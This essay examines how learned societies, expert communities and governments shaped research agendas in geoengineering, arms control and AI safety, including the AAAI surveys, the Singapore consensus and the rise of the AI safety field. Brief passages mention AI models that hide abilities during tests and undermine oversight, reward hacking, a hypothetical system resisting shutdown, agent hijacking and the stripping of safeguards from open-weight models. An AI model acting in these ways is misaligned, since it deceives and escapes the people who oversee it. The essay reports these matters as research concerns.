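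The timing seems to favour Crutzen over the Royal Society, but most of the 2008 papers were about removing carbon, whereas Crutzen had written about reflecting sunlight. The most cited ones included reviews of carbon capture and of greenhouse gases from farming, topics that hardly needed Crutzen's essay to make them respectable. His influence is more plausible in research on reflecting sunlight. Oldham and colleagues found only 16 publications on it from 1990 to 2007, then 15 in 2008 alone and 49 in 2013. The Royal Society's report can't have caused the jump in 2008. It could have contributed to the later rise, but so could Crutzen's essay, or the early papers themselves, which gave modellers something to check and extend.

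These counts are also a problematic way to judge the report, because Oldham and colleagues built their search partly around the techniques that the Royal Society had listed in 2009. They counted papers that fitted the definition of geoengineering even if the word never appeared in them. They included work on storing carbon in soil, for example, although the Royal Society had questioned whether this was geoengineering or ordinary mitigation. Some of the field's apparent growth before 2009 therefore comes from papers that count only under a later definition. Oldham and colleagues also warn that some scientists may attach a fashionable label to work they were already doing, while others avoid it. The number of publications that used the term "geoengineering" surged in 2012 and 2013. The report may have contributed to this, since a definition from a national academy makes a label safer to use,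 but the surge does not show that scientists changed what they studied.

Other events also drew attention to geoengineering. In May 2008, after campaigning by non-governmental groups, the parties to the United Nations Convention on Biological Diversity asked governments to hold back ocean fertilisation until there was an adequate scientific basis for it. *Science*, *Nature* and *New Scientist* covered the dispute, and the count of 825 publications includes news items. In 2012, only 101 of the 140 publications were articles. Some of the growth was therefore in discussion of geoengineering, much of it hostile.

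Researchers kept working on geoengineering despite that hostility. In 2010 the convention's parties extended their de facto moratorium to geoengineering as a whole, and journalists wrote headlines about a ban. Publications on carbon removal and on sunlight reflection both rose every year from 2010 to 2013. The total number of geoengineering publications fell from 115 to 107 in 2011 because fewer people wrote about geoengineering as a general topic.

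In 1994 another learned society, the American Association for the Advancement of Science, held a symposium at its annual meeting on whether humanity could or should engineer the climate. The journal *Climatic Change* printed a selection of the papers in 1996, which produced the first significant spike in the data. No sustained growth followed, and for the next decade most climate scientists worked on other things. Between 1994 and 2006, the prospects for cutting emissions came to look worse, and a Nobel laureate changed his mind about what that implied. Either change might explain why the topic caught on the second time.

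The report's influence on British research funding and public debate is easier to trace. It recommended public dialogue about geoengineering, and the Natural Environment Research Council, one of Britain's public research funders, responded with a large exercise called *Experiment Earth?*, which ran from February to May 2010 with the society as a partner. Its facilitators adopted the report's two categories and offered participants nine options, from white roofs to mirrors in space. The research councils then funded a project to assess geoengineering proposals and another, called SPICE, to find out whether stratospheric particles were feasible. Both had their own public workshops. Bellamy and Lezaun's evidence is close to the step-by-step tracing that Haas recommends for showing influence. They identify the recommendation, an organisation that took it up almost at once, and categories that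 passed from the report into the workshop materials.

The report also addressed an objection that might have kept people away, which was that work on geoengineering would create a moral hazard by weakening the will to cut emissions. The society had commissioned four focus groups and a telephone survey, and the focus groups suggested that the prospect of geoengineering could even strengthen people's resolve. The report concluded that there was little empirical evidence for the moral hazard argument. That was true, but four focus groups are also very little evidence against it, and what members of the public say about a technology they have just heard of is a poor guide to how governments would behave if it were available.

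Some of the people running the dialogues came to worry that merely discussing geoengineering was making it a more real policy option. A review of *Experiment Earth?* found that facilitators had often asked participants to imagine a climate emergency, which "artificially enhanced the acceptability of conducting research". They had also likened stratospheric particles to volcanic eruptions and presented biochar, a charcoal that stores carbon in soil, as a natural process. Later workshops in 2011 and 2012 deliberately put geoengineering back among other responses to climate change. According to Bellamy and Lezaun, many of the natural scientists involved in the first assessments also feared that the idea was becoming established too quickly.

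With its report, the Royal Society seems to have endorsed the growth in publications more than caused it. There is good evidence that the report shaped how British funders and facilitators organised the subject, but much weaker evidence that it led climate scientists to take up problems they would otherwise have left alone. A sharper test would compare the growth of research in Britain, where the research councils acted on the report, with growth in the United States and Germany, where the three institutions with the most publications on sunlight reflection were based.

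### AAAI on the future of its own field

In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up a panel on long-term AI futures. It met in February 2009 at Asilomar, the Californian conference centre where biologists had agreed on limits to genetic engineering in 1975. The panel's interim report that August recorded overall scepticism about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems would rapidly improve themselves, and about a large-scale loss of control over AI. The panel did see value in research on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems, to avoid surprises.

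A panel's report can make a question respectable to ask while making one of the answers less respectable to hold. After this one, researchers who feared a loss of control could say that the field's main learned society had discussed their worry, but colleagues who thought the worry silly could reply that the panel mostly agreed with them.

By the time AAAI convened its next panel on the future of the field, the subject had become ordinary. Francesca Rossi of IBM, AAAI's president, chose 24 experienced researchers, who worked from summer 2024 to spring 2025 on a report covering 17 topics. They included Horvitz and Bart Selman of Cornell, who had led the 2009 panel together. AAAI (2025) says ethics and safety have become central themes at all major AI conferences, and it gives them a chapter between the ones on evaluation and on robots. The 2009 panel can't be credited with much of this change,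 which mostly happened outside AAAI. In the intervening 16 years, AI became vastly more capable, companies and foundations spent heavily on it, and a separate community of safety researchers grew up.

The second panel also surveyed the association's members and others in its community, and 475 people responded. Of these, 67 per cent gave a university as their main affiliation and 19 per cent a corporate research laboratory. About a fifth were students, and just over half worked in North America. Asked about scaling up current approaches, 76 per cent thought it unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people in all areas. And 77 per cent prioritised designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over pursuing general intelligence directly.

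Respondents could choose which topics to answer questions on, and only slightly more than 55 per cent chose reasoning, for example. If the questions on general intelligence worked the same way, the 76 per cent is a share of only those who cared enough about the subject to answer. The sample and the panel also leaned towards universities. No panel member listed OpenAI, Anthropic or Google as an employer, although two Google researchers contributed to chapters. People who build the largest systems may know things about scaling that academics do not, but they also have more reason to believe in it.

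The answers on reasoning suggest why so many respondents doubted scaling. About 62 per cent thought that human-level reasoning would require at least half of the techniques to be symbolic, meaning they manipulate explicit rules and logic instead of learning patterns from data. On this view, language models lack much of what a reasoning system needs. Yet when AAAI asked which properties a process must have to count as reasoning, only 37 per cent picked guaranteed correctness. The chapter's chairs, who have long records in automated reasoning and planning, seemed disappointed and suggested "an effort may be warranted" to explain the successes of formal methods better. Learned societies rarely try to raise a topic's standing more openly than this. If the attempt worked, AAAI's conferences should have received more papers on formal reasoning after March 2025, beyond any increase that new tools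 would explain.

These are views from early 2025, and AI has changed a great deal since. In November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem that is an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP and had been open since the late 1970s, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) described in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. QbitAI (2026), in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, reported that an OpenAI model had scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, where the best score 14 months earlier had been about 5 per cent. Progress on everyday professional work has been less complete. Epoch AI (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six recent models on tasks from its own research and found that none met the standard it expects of its employees on any task.

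Whether this refutes the 76 per cent depends on what counts as a current approach, since developers have changed their training methods as well as adding computing power. The proofs of VP ≠ VNP come with versions that a program called Lean can check line by line. A defender of symbolic methods could point out that Lean is a symbolic method, and that AAAI's panel had recommended combining learning with formal reasoning. But the AI systems found the proofs, which mathematicians had failed to do for more than four decades. AI researchers ought to be asked again before anyone quotes the 2025 survey as their current opinion. The 77 per cent may have held up better, because it concerns what people want and not what they expect, though seeing the risks and benefits more closely could have changed that too.

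The doubts that respondents expressed in 2025 did not stop the field from scaling. AAAI attributes this mostly to resources, saying that more and more AI researchers work in companies because companies have the hardware. Resources may also shape research within universities, on a smaller scale. According to the chapter on AI agents, multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several systems learn by trial and error alongside one another, became the biggest area of its subfield, perhaps partly because the experiments are quick and don't need expensive equipment. The same chapter criticizes the area for lacking a clear direction or application. Respondents used language models more often than any other technique for agents, yet several objected in written answers to the field's overemphasis on these models. A researcher can doubt an approach and still use it because it works well enough and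 everyone else has tools for it.

A survey like AAAI's might change that if doubters had wrongly assumed that most of their colleagues believed in scaling, a situation known as pluralistic ignorance. But AAAI published only what its respondents believed, not what they thought their colleagues believed, so there is no way to know how many of them were surprised by the 76 per cent figure.

AAAI has also lost some of its power to keep topics out. According to its report, researchers in many areas of AI now routinely release papers without waiting for peer review, and the number of papers is straining the review system. In 1950, a journal could keep most of the field from reading a paper by rejecting it. A conference rejection today still matters to a student looking for a job, who loses a line on their CV, but it does little to stop the idea from spreading. For a topic with outside supporters,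 a society's disapproval is probably less of an obstacle than it used to be.

For both panels, AAAI held a meeting of senior people followed by a report, and in 2025 it added the survey. The survey is useful evidence of what part of the field believed. AAAI could plausibly have moved people from one problem to another through these panels, but neither panel shows that it did.

### A society for safe and ethical AI

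Researchers can also start a new society to get their topic taken seriously. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), a non-profit, held its first conference in Paris in February 2025, just before an intergovernmental summit on AI. Its president, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, also sat on AAAI's 2025 panel, so researchers can be active in both societies.

IASEAI's main instrument is its conference. In a general society, an author who writes about preventing harm from AI may get a reviewer who thinks the subject isn't proper computer science. Reviewers at a conference devoted to safety and ethics already accept that the subject matters, so they can concentrate on the quality of the work. But publication there may do less to convince sceptics, who can regard the conference as a group of people who already agree with each other.

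It is too early to know whether IASEAI has changed anyone's research. Attendance could be growing because the conference attracts people who already work on safety, rather than because it persuades others to start. Stronger evidence would be that members who had worked on something else moved to safety after their first conference more often than similar researchers who applied but could not get a place.

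## When do expert networks change government policy, and what does policy do to their research?

Scientists can influence a government without working through a learned society. The sociologist Diana Crane studied international scientific groups and found that political influence often came from a committee of experts, which might or might not belong to a society. Haas took her finding as support for his view that experts who share causal beliefs can work through whatever committees and ministries they sit in. Haas and another political scientist, Emanuel Adler, each studied a case of this in detail.

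### Pollution in the Mediterranean

In the early 1970s the governments around the Mediterranean disagreed about pollution and much else. Several developing countries suspected that pollution rules were a way for richer countries to hold back their industry. The governments still adopted the Mediterranean Action Plan, developed by the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), in 1975. In 1980 they added a protocol on pollution from land, which was a much larger commitment than the early rules on dumping from ships because it applied to factories and town sewers.

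Haas (1989), in *Do regimes matter?*, gave much of the credit to a group of ecologists and like-minded officials at UNEP and in national governments. They saw the sea as a single ecosystem, so they thought a plan that dealt with oil tankers but ignored rivers and sewage would fail. Other marine scientists worked with them, but Haas later explained that he counted these scientists as allies rather than members of the epistemic community because they shared only some of the ecologists' causal beliefs and policy concerns.

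In this case, the experts gained much of their power only after the agreement. UNEP coordinated research and monitoring by laboratories around the sea, and provided equipment and training to those that lacked them. This gave local scientists data about their own coasts, which made them useful to their governments. Governments were also creating posts for such people, as 118 countries set up agencies for the environment and natural resources between 1972 and 1982. Experts in these agencies pressed their governments to comply with the plan and argued for stronger and broader rules. Algeria, whose leaders had regarded environmental protection as a concern of rich countries, came to support the plan.

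So the ecologists' influence inside national governments can't fully explain why those governments signed in 1975. It better explains why they later did more than they had first agreed to.

The plan also affected what the laboratories studied. To take part, a laboratory had to measure particular pollutants, such as mercury in fish and shellfish, using methods that made its results comparable with those of other laboratories. Some of its scientists may have wanted to do this anyway, but for others, a government agreement had made this kind of marine science much easier to do than the alternatives.

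Haas's evidence is mainly about what governments did, and it doesn't show that the sea got cleaner. A government can pass the right laws and still build sewage works more slowly than its coastal towns grow. Frantzi, in *International environmental regime effectiveness*, calls the plan's effectiveness ambiguous.

### Nuclear arms control

In *The emergence of cooperation*, Adler (1992) argues that an American epistemic community played a key role in creating the international understanding and practice of nuclear arms control. Its members were strategists and scientists at places like Harvard, MIT and the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. They worked out their main ideas in the late 1950s and early 1960s.

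They believed that each superpower would be safer if both could retaliate after a surprise attack, since neither could then gain by striking first. Enemies could therefore share an interest in limiting the weapons that made a first strike tempting, even if they kept thousands of others. This made arms control a different aim from disarmament. Their reasoning also implied that a good defence against missiles could be dangerous. A country that could block retaliation might be tempted to attack, and its rival, fearing this, might build more missiles.

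Adler argues that the experts had influence because no two countries had ever fought a nuclear war with each other. Leaders' expectations of such a war therefore depended on abstract models, which the experts had built. Generals could claim to know more than economists about tank warfare, but they had no experience to support the same claim about nuclear war.

The experts reached officials mainly by taking government posts themselves. Jerome Wiesner, an MIT engineer, became President Kennedy's science adviser, and Robert McNamara brought RAND analysts into the Pentagon. Others met Soviet scientists at the Pugwash conferences, which were unofficial meetings on nuclear weapons. In 1967 McNamara argued against missile defences to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, who disagreed because he thought defending one's country was plainly moral. Five years later the United States and the Soviet Union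 signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which restricted such defences.

Kosygin's refusal supports Adler's account, since it suggests that Soviet leaders did not already hold the American theory. But it doesn't show why they later changed their position. Missile defences were expensive and worked badly, and Soviet leaders had good reason to avoid a race against richer and more technically advanced opponents. They could have signed the treaty for those reasons without accepting the theory.

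The effect of arms control on research is easier to see, and the best example is seismology. Negotiators who wanted to ban nuclear tests needed a way to distinguish underground explosions from earthquakes, so the American government paid for a worldwide network of standard seismometers in the early 1960s, and seismology grew enormously. Although the government had not funded the network to find out whether the continents move, its records later helped confirm that they do, as du Toit had maintained when few geophysicists agreed with him.

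Some people who worry about AI have looked to Adler's study for practical guidance. *linkpost the emergence of cooperation*, a post on a forum for effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good), recommends his article as evidence that expert communities can greatly influence powerful institutions through strategic action. It likens the arms controllers to effective altruists, and a commenter there had already drawn on Adler for lessons about governing military AI. Such lessons are useful only if the conditions that helped the arms controllers also hold for AI.

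### When officials listen

Haas thinks scientists and other specialists become important to policy only when officials don't understand how a physical or social process works, or what an action would lead to. If officials are instead unsure what a rival government intends, they can ask diplomats or spies. Officials often don't notice that they lack the specialists' knowledge until there is a crisis. Experts can cause that crisis themselves by publishing a report that gets into the news.

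Uncertainty helps experts for a political reason as well. If leaders don't know who will gain or lose from a policy, they can't easily tell which position is in their own interest or who their allies will be. But uncertainty can also work against the experts. Haas notes that officials may use the figures they receive to justify waiting, hoping that somebody else will be responsible later.

The experts also have to agree. When the evidence is ambiguous and they divide into factions, Haas writes, officials tend to decide more on political grounds than technical ones. The experts don't have to be right, because his theory is about influence. Agreement doesn't always lead to cooperation, either. With international commodity agreements, new knowledge led to a consensus that not all the countries involved would gain, and their attempts to coordinate collapsed.

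Experts with posts inside government can keep their influence after a crisis has passed. They can draft rules, answer routine questions, and shape the briefings that later ministers rely on. Haas thought that access to advisory and regulatory bodies might matter as much as knowledge, because governments given the same scientific evidence have often reacted differently.

Even all this may not be enough if the subject is too political. In the same collection as Adler's article, John Ikenberry studied the British and American economists who helped plan the economic order after the Second World War. Haas treats this as a limiting case, because the experts' agreement was possible only in areas removed from "the political whirl". Earlier research had similarly found that informal alliances between officials in different countries weakened once an issue became important enough for national leaders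 to take over.

Haas sets no threshold for any of these conditions. He doesn't say how many experts have to agree or how senior their posts must be, so anyone applying the theory can be tempted to choose the threshold after seeing the outcome.

### Would governments have acted anyway?

Critics also complain that scholars identify epistemic communities by their success. Scientists recommend many things at any one time, and officials adopt the ones they can tolerate. If a scholar starts with an adopted policy and looks back for the people who recommended it, those people will seem influential, and the scholar will miss experts whose advice was not adopted.

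Haas recommends comparing countries with each other and over time. This works well for the Mediterranean, which has many countries on its shores, but less well for arms control, which involved only two superpowers. Neither case shows how often experts succeed. Haas reports that earlier studies found scientists had at best a slight and short-lived influence on American policy and regulation. Those findings may be a better guide to the usual outcome than a collection of famous agreements.

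Sceptics also argue that states follow experts when it suits them. Haas accepts much of this, agreeing that leaders sometimes ask for advice to justify what they have already decided and can blame the experts if the policy fails. But he replies that experts whom leaders call in for political reasons may still impose their own views.

Researchers can use process tracing, the step-by-step method Haas recommends, to decide between these accounts. The most informative moments are those when experts and their employer or government wanted different things. In the ozone dispute, for example, atmospheric scientists who worked for a company held to their scientific beliefs even when these conflicted with the company's immediate economic needs. Algeria's change of position is also informative because its leaders had been on record with the opposite view.

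Even then, governments choose whom to appoint, and one that was already beginning to favour pollution control would be more likely to hire ecologists. Its later policies would then look like the ecologists' doing. The comparison would be more convincing if some of the ecologists had got their posts for unrelated reasons, such as a reshuffle or an inherited department.

Experts also may not be entirely independent of the state. Haas cites scholars who argue that career prospects and funding agencies' preferences affect which research programmes specialists choose. If so, a government that asks for independent advice may get advice that partly reflects its own earlier priorities.

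### From Bletchley to Singapore

AI seemed to meet the first condition in 2023. ChatGPT had come out in November 2022, and few officials understood how such systems worked or how fast they would improve. Prominent researchers added to the alarm in May 2023, when hundreds of experts and public figures, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

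In November 2023 the British government held an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most advanced AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute. Both institutes gave researchers posts inside government, in line with Haas's theory. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on alignment at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, joined the British institute, and Paul Christiano, another former OpenAI alignment researcher, became head of AI safety at the American one.

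The summit also led to the *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio chairs. An interim version appeared in May 2024, the first full report in January 2025 and a second in February 2026. Its writers review the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what harm it might cause and how people might prevent it. They describe disagreements between experts and don't recommend policies. A researcher can therefore help write it without sharing Bengio's views about catastrophe, so a long list of contributors is not evidence that AI experts share a causal theory.

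In April 2025, more than 100 participants from 11 countries met in Singapore to discuss which research should come next. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) drew on the *International AI Safety Report* and 12 other agendas, including those of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. It also used work from the British institute and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that houses the American institute.

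The writers revised the document over several rounds of comments to bring out points of broad agreement. This makes it poor evidence of how much researchers agree, because a proposal that divided them was unlikely to survive the process.

It would also be hard to show that the consensus changed anyone's research. If Anthropic or the British institute later worked on the listed topics, they might only have been following the plans they had contributed. A better test would look at researchers whose agendas were not among the sources. It would compare how much they worked on the listed topics, and on similar topics the writers left out, before and after May 2025.

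### What changed in a year

The organisers held a second meeting in May 2026. That July they published *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, in which Casper and Mindermann (2026) revised the earlier agenda with other writers.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | More than 100 people, 11 countries | More than 100 people, 13 countries |
| Main areas of research | Assessing risk; developing safer systems; controlling systems after deployment | The same three, plus societal resilience |
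| Starting point | *International AI Safety Report* and 12 other agendas | The 2025 agenda, updated for the past year's events |
| Advice on current practice | None as a separate document | A companion report on managing AI agents |

Societal resilience means preparing institutions and infrastructure to withstand AI failures and misuse that weren't prevented. It includes patching software faster, reporting incidents and screening orders for synthetic DNA. The writers made it a separate area because the growing number of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. It gets about six pages, compared with four for control and fourteen for developing safer systems.

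Most of the other new priorities also have an event or a measurement to justify them. New AI tools had increased the number of real vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000 per cent. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, were an estimated 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. Safeguards on open-weight models are relatively easy to strip out, so the 2026 agenda calls for training data that excludes dangerous material, and for ways to remove dangerous knowledge that make it hard to train back in.

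The agenda also gives more attention to AI systems that undermine oversight, such as a model that recognises a test and hides what it can do. Developers also increasingly use AI to supervise other AI, including in safety evaluations, which may make it hard for people to check whether the supervision works. Casper and Mindermann now call behaviour that undermines oversight a major challenge to safety testing in practice, though some officials might have thought these worries speculative in 2025.

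New technical facts seem to explain most of these changes. The agenda doesn't present them as the result of researchers adopting new values or a new theory of AI risk. But shared beliefs affected how the writers responded to the facts. For example, they could have responded to more misuse by putting all the extra effort into preventing it, but they promoted resilience because they believed that prevention would keep failing.

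Commercial demand is more visible in the roughly 30-page companion report, which sets out ten principles for AI agents, such as giving an agent no more access than it needs. Casper and Mindermann say the report meets a timely need from industry, and that uncertainty about agents' reliability and security has become a barrier to adoption. The report draws on practices that leading developers described to its writers. This work could prevent harm and also help the same developers sell agents.

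That may be why the two groups could agree. The policy note in the 2026 agenda argues that sharing much of what safety researchers learn serves every party, with little or no loss of competitive advantage. Endorsing the Singapore agenda doesn't require anyone to give up a model, whereas the arms controllers had to persuade each superpower to give up weapons it might otherwise have built. The policy note also gives each area, from cyberattacks to children's safety, its own list of urgent research, but it doesn't rank the areas, so a funder who can pay for only one will need some other way to choose.

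### Two institutes drop "safety"

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical weapons and cyberattacks, and not on bias or freedom of speech. In June the US Department of Commerce turned its own institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

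Both changes came after elections had brought in new governments. The first full *International AI Safety Report* had appeared only in January 2025, and AI experts had not concluded that the risks were smaller. The timing fits both the sceptics' view that states follow experts when it suits them and the finding that leaders take over once an issue becomes important. By then governments saw AI as a source of growth and an area of competition with China. At the Paris summit in February, the American vice-president, J. D. Vance, said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities and not its safety.

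The British institute's research changed only partly with its name. It gave up its focus on bias, which the government had mentioned among the risks to examine when it founded the institute, and set up a team with the Home Office to study criminal misuse. But it went on testing models for dangerous chemical, biological and cyber abilities, and it expanded its work on alignment, which had little to do with security in the ordinary sense. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, which funds alignment research outside the institute. This work could fit under the new name because the institute could describe a loss of control over AI as a threat to security.

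The American institute's research changed more. In November 2024 the two institutes published a joint test of an Anthropic model, covering its biological, cyber and software abilities and its safeguards. In January 2025 the American institute published work on agent hijacking, in which someone hides instructions in material an AI agent reads. Under its new name, it evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025. It tested for agent hijacking again, but it also compared the models' performance and cost with those of American models and checked how often they repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives. Unlike the earlier tests, that comparison served a trade and foreign policy aim.

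Some of the change came before the renaming in June 2025, which was therefore more a sign of the new policy than its cause. *Wired* reported in March that NIST had sent its outside research partners a revised agreement. NIST had removed "AI safety" and "AI fairness" from the skills it wanted and asked partners to prioritise reducing "ideological bias".

This evidence covers only two institutes over less than a year, and published projects are an imperfect record of what their staff worked on. Some of the projects published after the renaming must have begun before it. A proper test would compare how many people each institute assigned to each topic, and would include institutes that kept their names. The Japanese and South Korean institutes still had "safety" in their names when their staff contributed to the 2026 Singapore agenda. Staff of the British institute and the European Union's AI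 Office also contributed, but nobody from the American centre did. Contributors took part as individuals, so the American absence may not reflect a decision in Washington.

### Do AI experts agree enough?

Haas's theory predicts that experts will have much less influence when they are divided. AI experts are divided about what the main problem is. The political scientist Hendrik Schopmans examined their rival framings in *From Coded Bias to Existential Threat* (2022). A framing defines a problem and so suggests who is an expert on it. If the problem is a hiring program that rejects women, a minister might ask for audits and consult people who study discrimination. If the problem is a future system that resists being switched off, she might fund alignment research and consult the people who do it.

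The two framings compete for a minister's time, although one person can take both problems seriously. Experts who hold one sometimes think the other distracts from the real danger. The two groups also disagree on factual questions, such as how capable AI will become and how soon. Most respondents to the question in AAAI's 2025 survey doubted that scaling would lead to general intelligence, while some researchers advising governments were warning that general intelligence might arrive within years.

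AI experts as a whole are therefore not an epistemic community by Haas's definition. A narrower group who fear a loss of control over AI may be one, since many of them share both a theory of how it could happen and a wish to prevent it. But a government that dislikes their advice can find other distinguished experts who disagree with them. The cetologists, or whale scientists, whom Haas discusses had to compete with the whaling industry's managers and with environmental campaigners. A minister could tell those three groups apart more easily than rival experts who are all professors of computer science.

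The 2026 Singapore agenda covers sexual-abuse imagery and the effects of chatbots on mental health alongside loss of control. That is some progress towards agreement, and recent incidents may have made each side's worries easier for the other to accept. But researchers can all sign a list that includes everyone's problem without sharing the beliefs about causes that Haas's condition requires. It would take a harder choice to show whether they share those beliefs, such as whether to delay a profitable model because of a risk that only some of them believe in.

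The arms controllers also disagreed about some things. When the United States debated building missile defences in 1969, Albert Wohlstetter, one of the best-known RAND strategists, supported them and Wiesner opposed them. But enough of the others shared one fairly narrow idea, that stability depends on both sides being able to retaliate, for it to end up in a treaty. The nearest equivalent in AI may be the idea that somebody other than the developer should test powerful models for dangerous abilities. People can accept this whether they expect catastrophe or want to prove that the fears are exaggerated. Both the British and the American institutes kept testing models after they changed their names.

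## How did AI safety researchers form a community, and why did it separate from AI ethics?

The people who first worried about losing control over AI mostly organised outside universities. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute about 25 years ago and wrote about machines that might rapidly improve themselves. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, many of today's prominent researchers say that his writings, including a very long Harry Potter fan fiction, helped bring them into the field. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom reached a more academic audience, first with a 2003 paper about a machine that pursues the harmless-sounding goal of making paperclips at humanity's expense, and later with his book *Superintelligence*. Stuart Russell founded a centre for alignment research at Berkeley in 2016. Most academics, though, dismissed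 the subject until quite recently.

Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* traces this way of thinking further back, to cybernetics (the study of feedback and control in machines and living things) and to transhumanism, whose followers hope to overcome human limitations with technology. Effective altruists later adopted this thinking too. Many of them accept longtermism, the view that improving the far future is among the most important things people can do, and human extinction would make that impossible.

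### One community or several?

In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton argue that people interested in effective altruism, longtermism, existential risk and artificial general intelligence now form one epistemic community. Its members learn what matters from the same books and organisations, then produce the research and forecasts that the next recruits read.

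In the Overthink podcast episode *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed said her team began in 2022 by looking at the FTX Future Fund, through which the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried gave money to longtermist causes. They noticed that people doing AI safety work had often studied computer science, engineering, statistics or mathematics, and sometimes physics or philosophy. Many had read *Superintelligence*, Toby Ord's *The Precipice* and William MacAskill's books on effective altruism. Ahmed also interviewed people in the field, partly for a companion study of alignment researchers' daily work.

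The team was likely to find effective altruists because it started from that fund, and Bankman-Fried was a prominent effective altruist who tended to support people who shared his views. If the team had started from a list of people who publish on the reliability of neural networks, it might have found a less close-knit field.

The team also used a looser definition of an epistemic community than Haas's. They looked for shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge, whereas Haas also requires shared causal beliefs and a common policy aim. Ahmed told Overthink that the community is very divided about regulation. Some members want to halt AI development until there are proper safeguards, while others take jobs at the companies developing it. By Haas's definition, the community sounds more like several epistemic communities that read the same work.

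It is also not always clear who belongs. Ahmed met people wearing effective altruism merchandise who said they weren't really effective altruists and just liked the community. Crooked Timber's *From Algorithmic Monoculture to Epistemic Monoculture?* (2023), an essay by one of the study's authors, observes that a growing number of newcomers have no ties to these movements but must still pass through institutions the movements shaped. This may be the study's most useful point for explaining research agendas, because a student who has never thought about the far future can end up working on a problem chosen by the longtermists who wrote the syllabus and run the fellowship.

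Ahmed and her colleagues both study and criticize the community. Their study appeared in *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power*, a 2024 special issue of the online journal First Monday. *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024) quotes the issue's editors as arguing that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists seem to limit what computer scientists can say in print. Ahmed says in UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed* that policymakers should listen to experts on AI's social effects equally, if not first. A member of the community might have described the same forums and fellowships as an ordinary young field teaching its students, though Ahmed's views don't make the study's description wrong.

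### From a belief to a research topic

The study looks at four places where the community develops and spreads its ideas: forums and career advice, forecasts, research papers, and prizes. In each, a general belief about AI can become somebody's research topic.

80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation with roots in effective altruism, judges problems by how important, tractable and neglected they are. As Ahmed recalls its reasoning, everybody was working on AI ethics and nobody on existential risk, which was hugely important and possible to reduce. A student who accepts this will choose alignment over bias in hiring software. But the conclusion depends on how she defines the problem, because many people were already working on harm from AI in general and hardly anyone on preventing extinction.

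Ahmed says AI safety is no longer neglected. Neglectedness as a criterion works rather like the prize in Kitcher's model, since it directs people towards uncrowded problems. Advisers who applied it consistently would therefore recommend safety less strongly as more people entered the field, unless they also came to think the danger was greater or closer.

On forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, researchers post work without waiting for peer review, and others build on it within days. Newcomers learn which questions will start a discussion. Transformer reports that LessWrong has historically endorsed some unsubstantiated claims, such as that AI systems will be "rational agents". Someone who believes this has a reason to study the mathematics of ideally rational agents. Someone who expects AI to be a messy product of its training data would probably start by experimenting on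 real models.

Forecasts about AI progress influence research by giving researchers a deadline. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, told the publication Transformer that someone who expects general intelligence to take off within two years might think, "We can't be standing around writing." Such a person will prefer quick experiments on current models and may not write up the results for a conference.

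Research papers can turn philosophical worries into problems engineers can work on. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which John Schulman co-wrote with Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and others, set out five: avoiding harmful side effects, preventing reward hacking (scoring well without doing what the designers wanted), overseeing systems whose work takes a lot of time or money to check, exploring safely, and coping with situations unlike those in training. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, link three of these to older fears: side effects to Bostrom's paperclip thought experiment, reward hacking to Yudkowsky's deceptive machines, and oversight to the difficulty of supervising a superintelligence.

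But an engineer can also study side effects with a simulated cleaning robot that knocks over a vase, without believing anything about superintelligence. This probably helped the paper's problems spread, and it makes their popularity weak evidence that fears about superintelligence spread with them.

Prizes can get people to work on a problem quickly. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered money for ways of getting an AI system to report what it knows, even when people can't check the answer. It received almost 200 proposals in about two months. Entrants had to accept the organisers' view of the problem, at least while writing their entries. Later that year the FTX Future Fund invited disagreement by offering up to $1.5 million for arguments that would substantially change its views on AI risk, but the fund collapsed before it could pay anyone. Because a prize gives people a financial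 reason to enter, the number of entries is weak evidence of how many shared the organisers' beliefs.

### How newcomers get in

The ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme (MATS) matches people early in their careers with experienced researchers who supervise them on a project. Transformer reports that applications rose roughly twentyfold in three years and that getting in is now nearly as hard as getting into Harvard. Applicants usually apply to work with particular mentors, who have a large say in whom to accept. The scholars learn by doing research in their mentor's area, alongside others doing the same.

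Whoever chooses the mentors therefore largely decides what newcomers will study. If 20 mentors each took four people, and eight of the mentors worked on interpretability, 32 of the 80 newcomers would study interpretability. Some would have chosen it anyway, but others might have preferred a topic that had no mentor.

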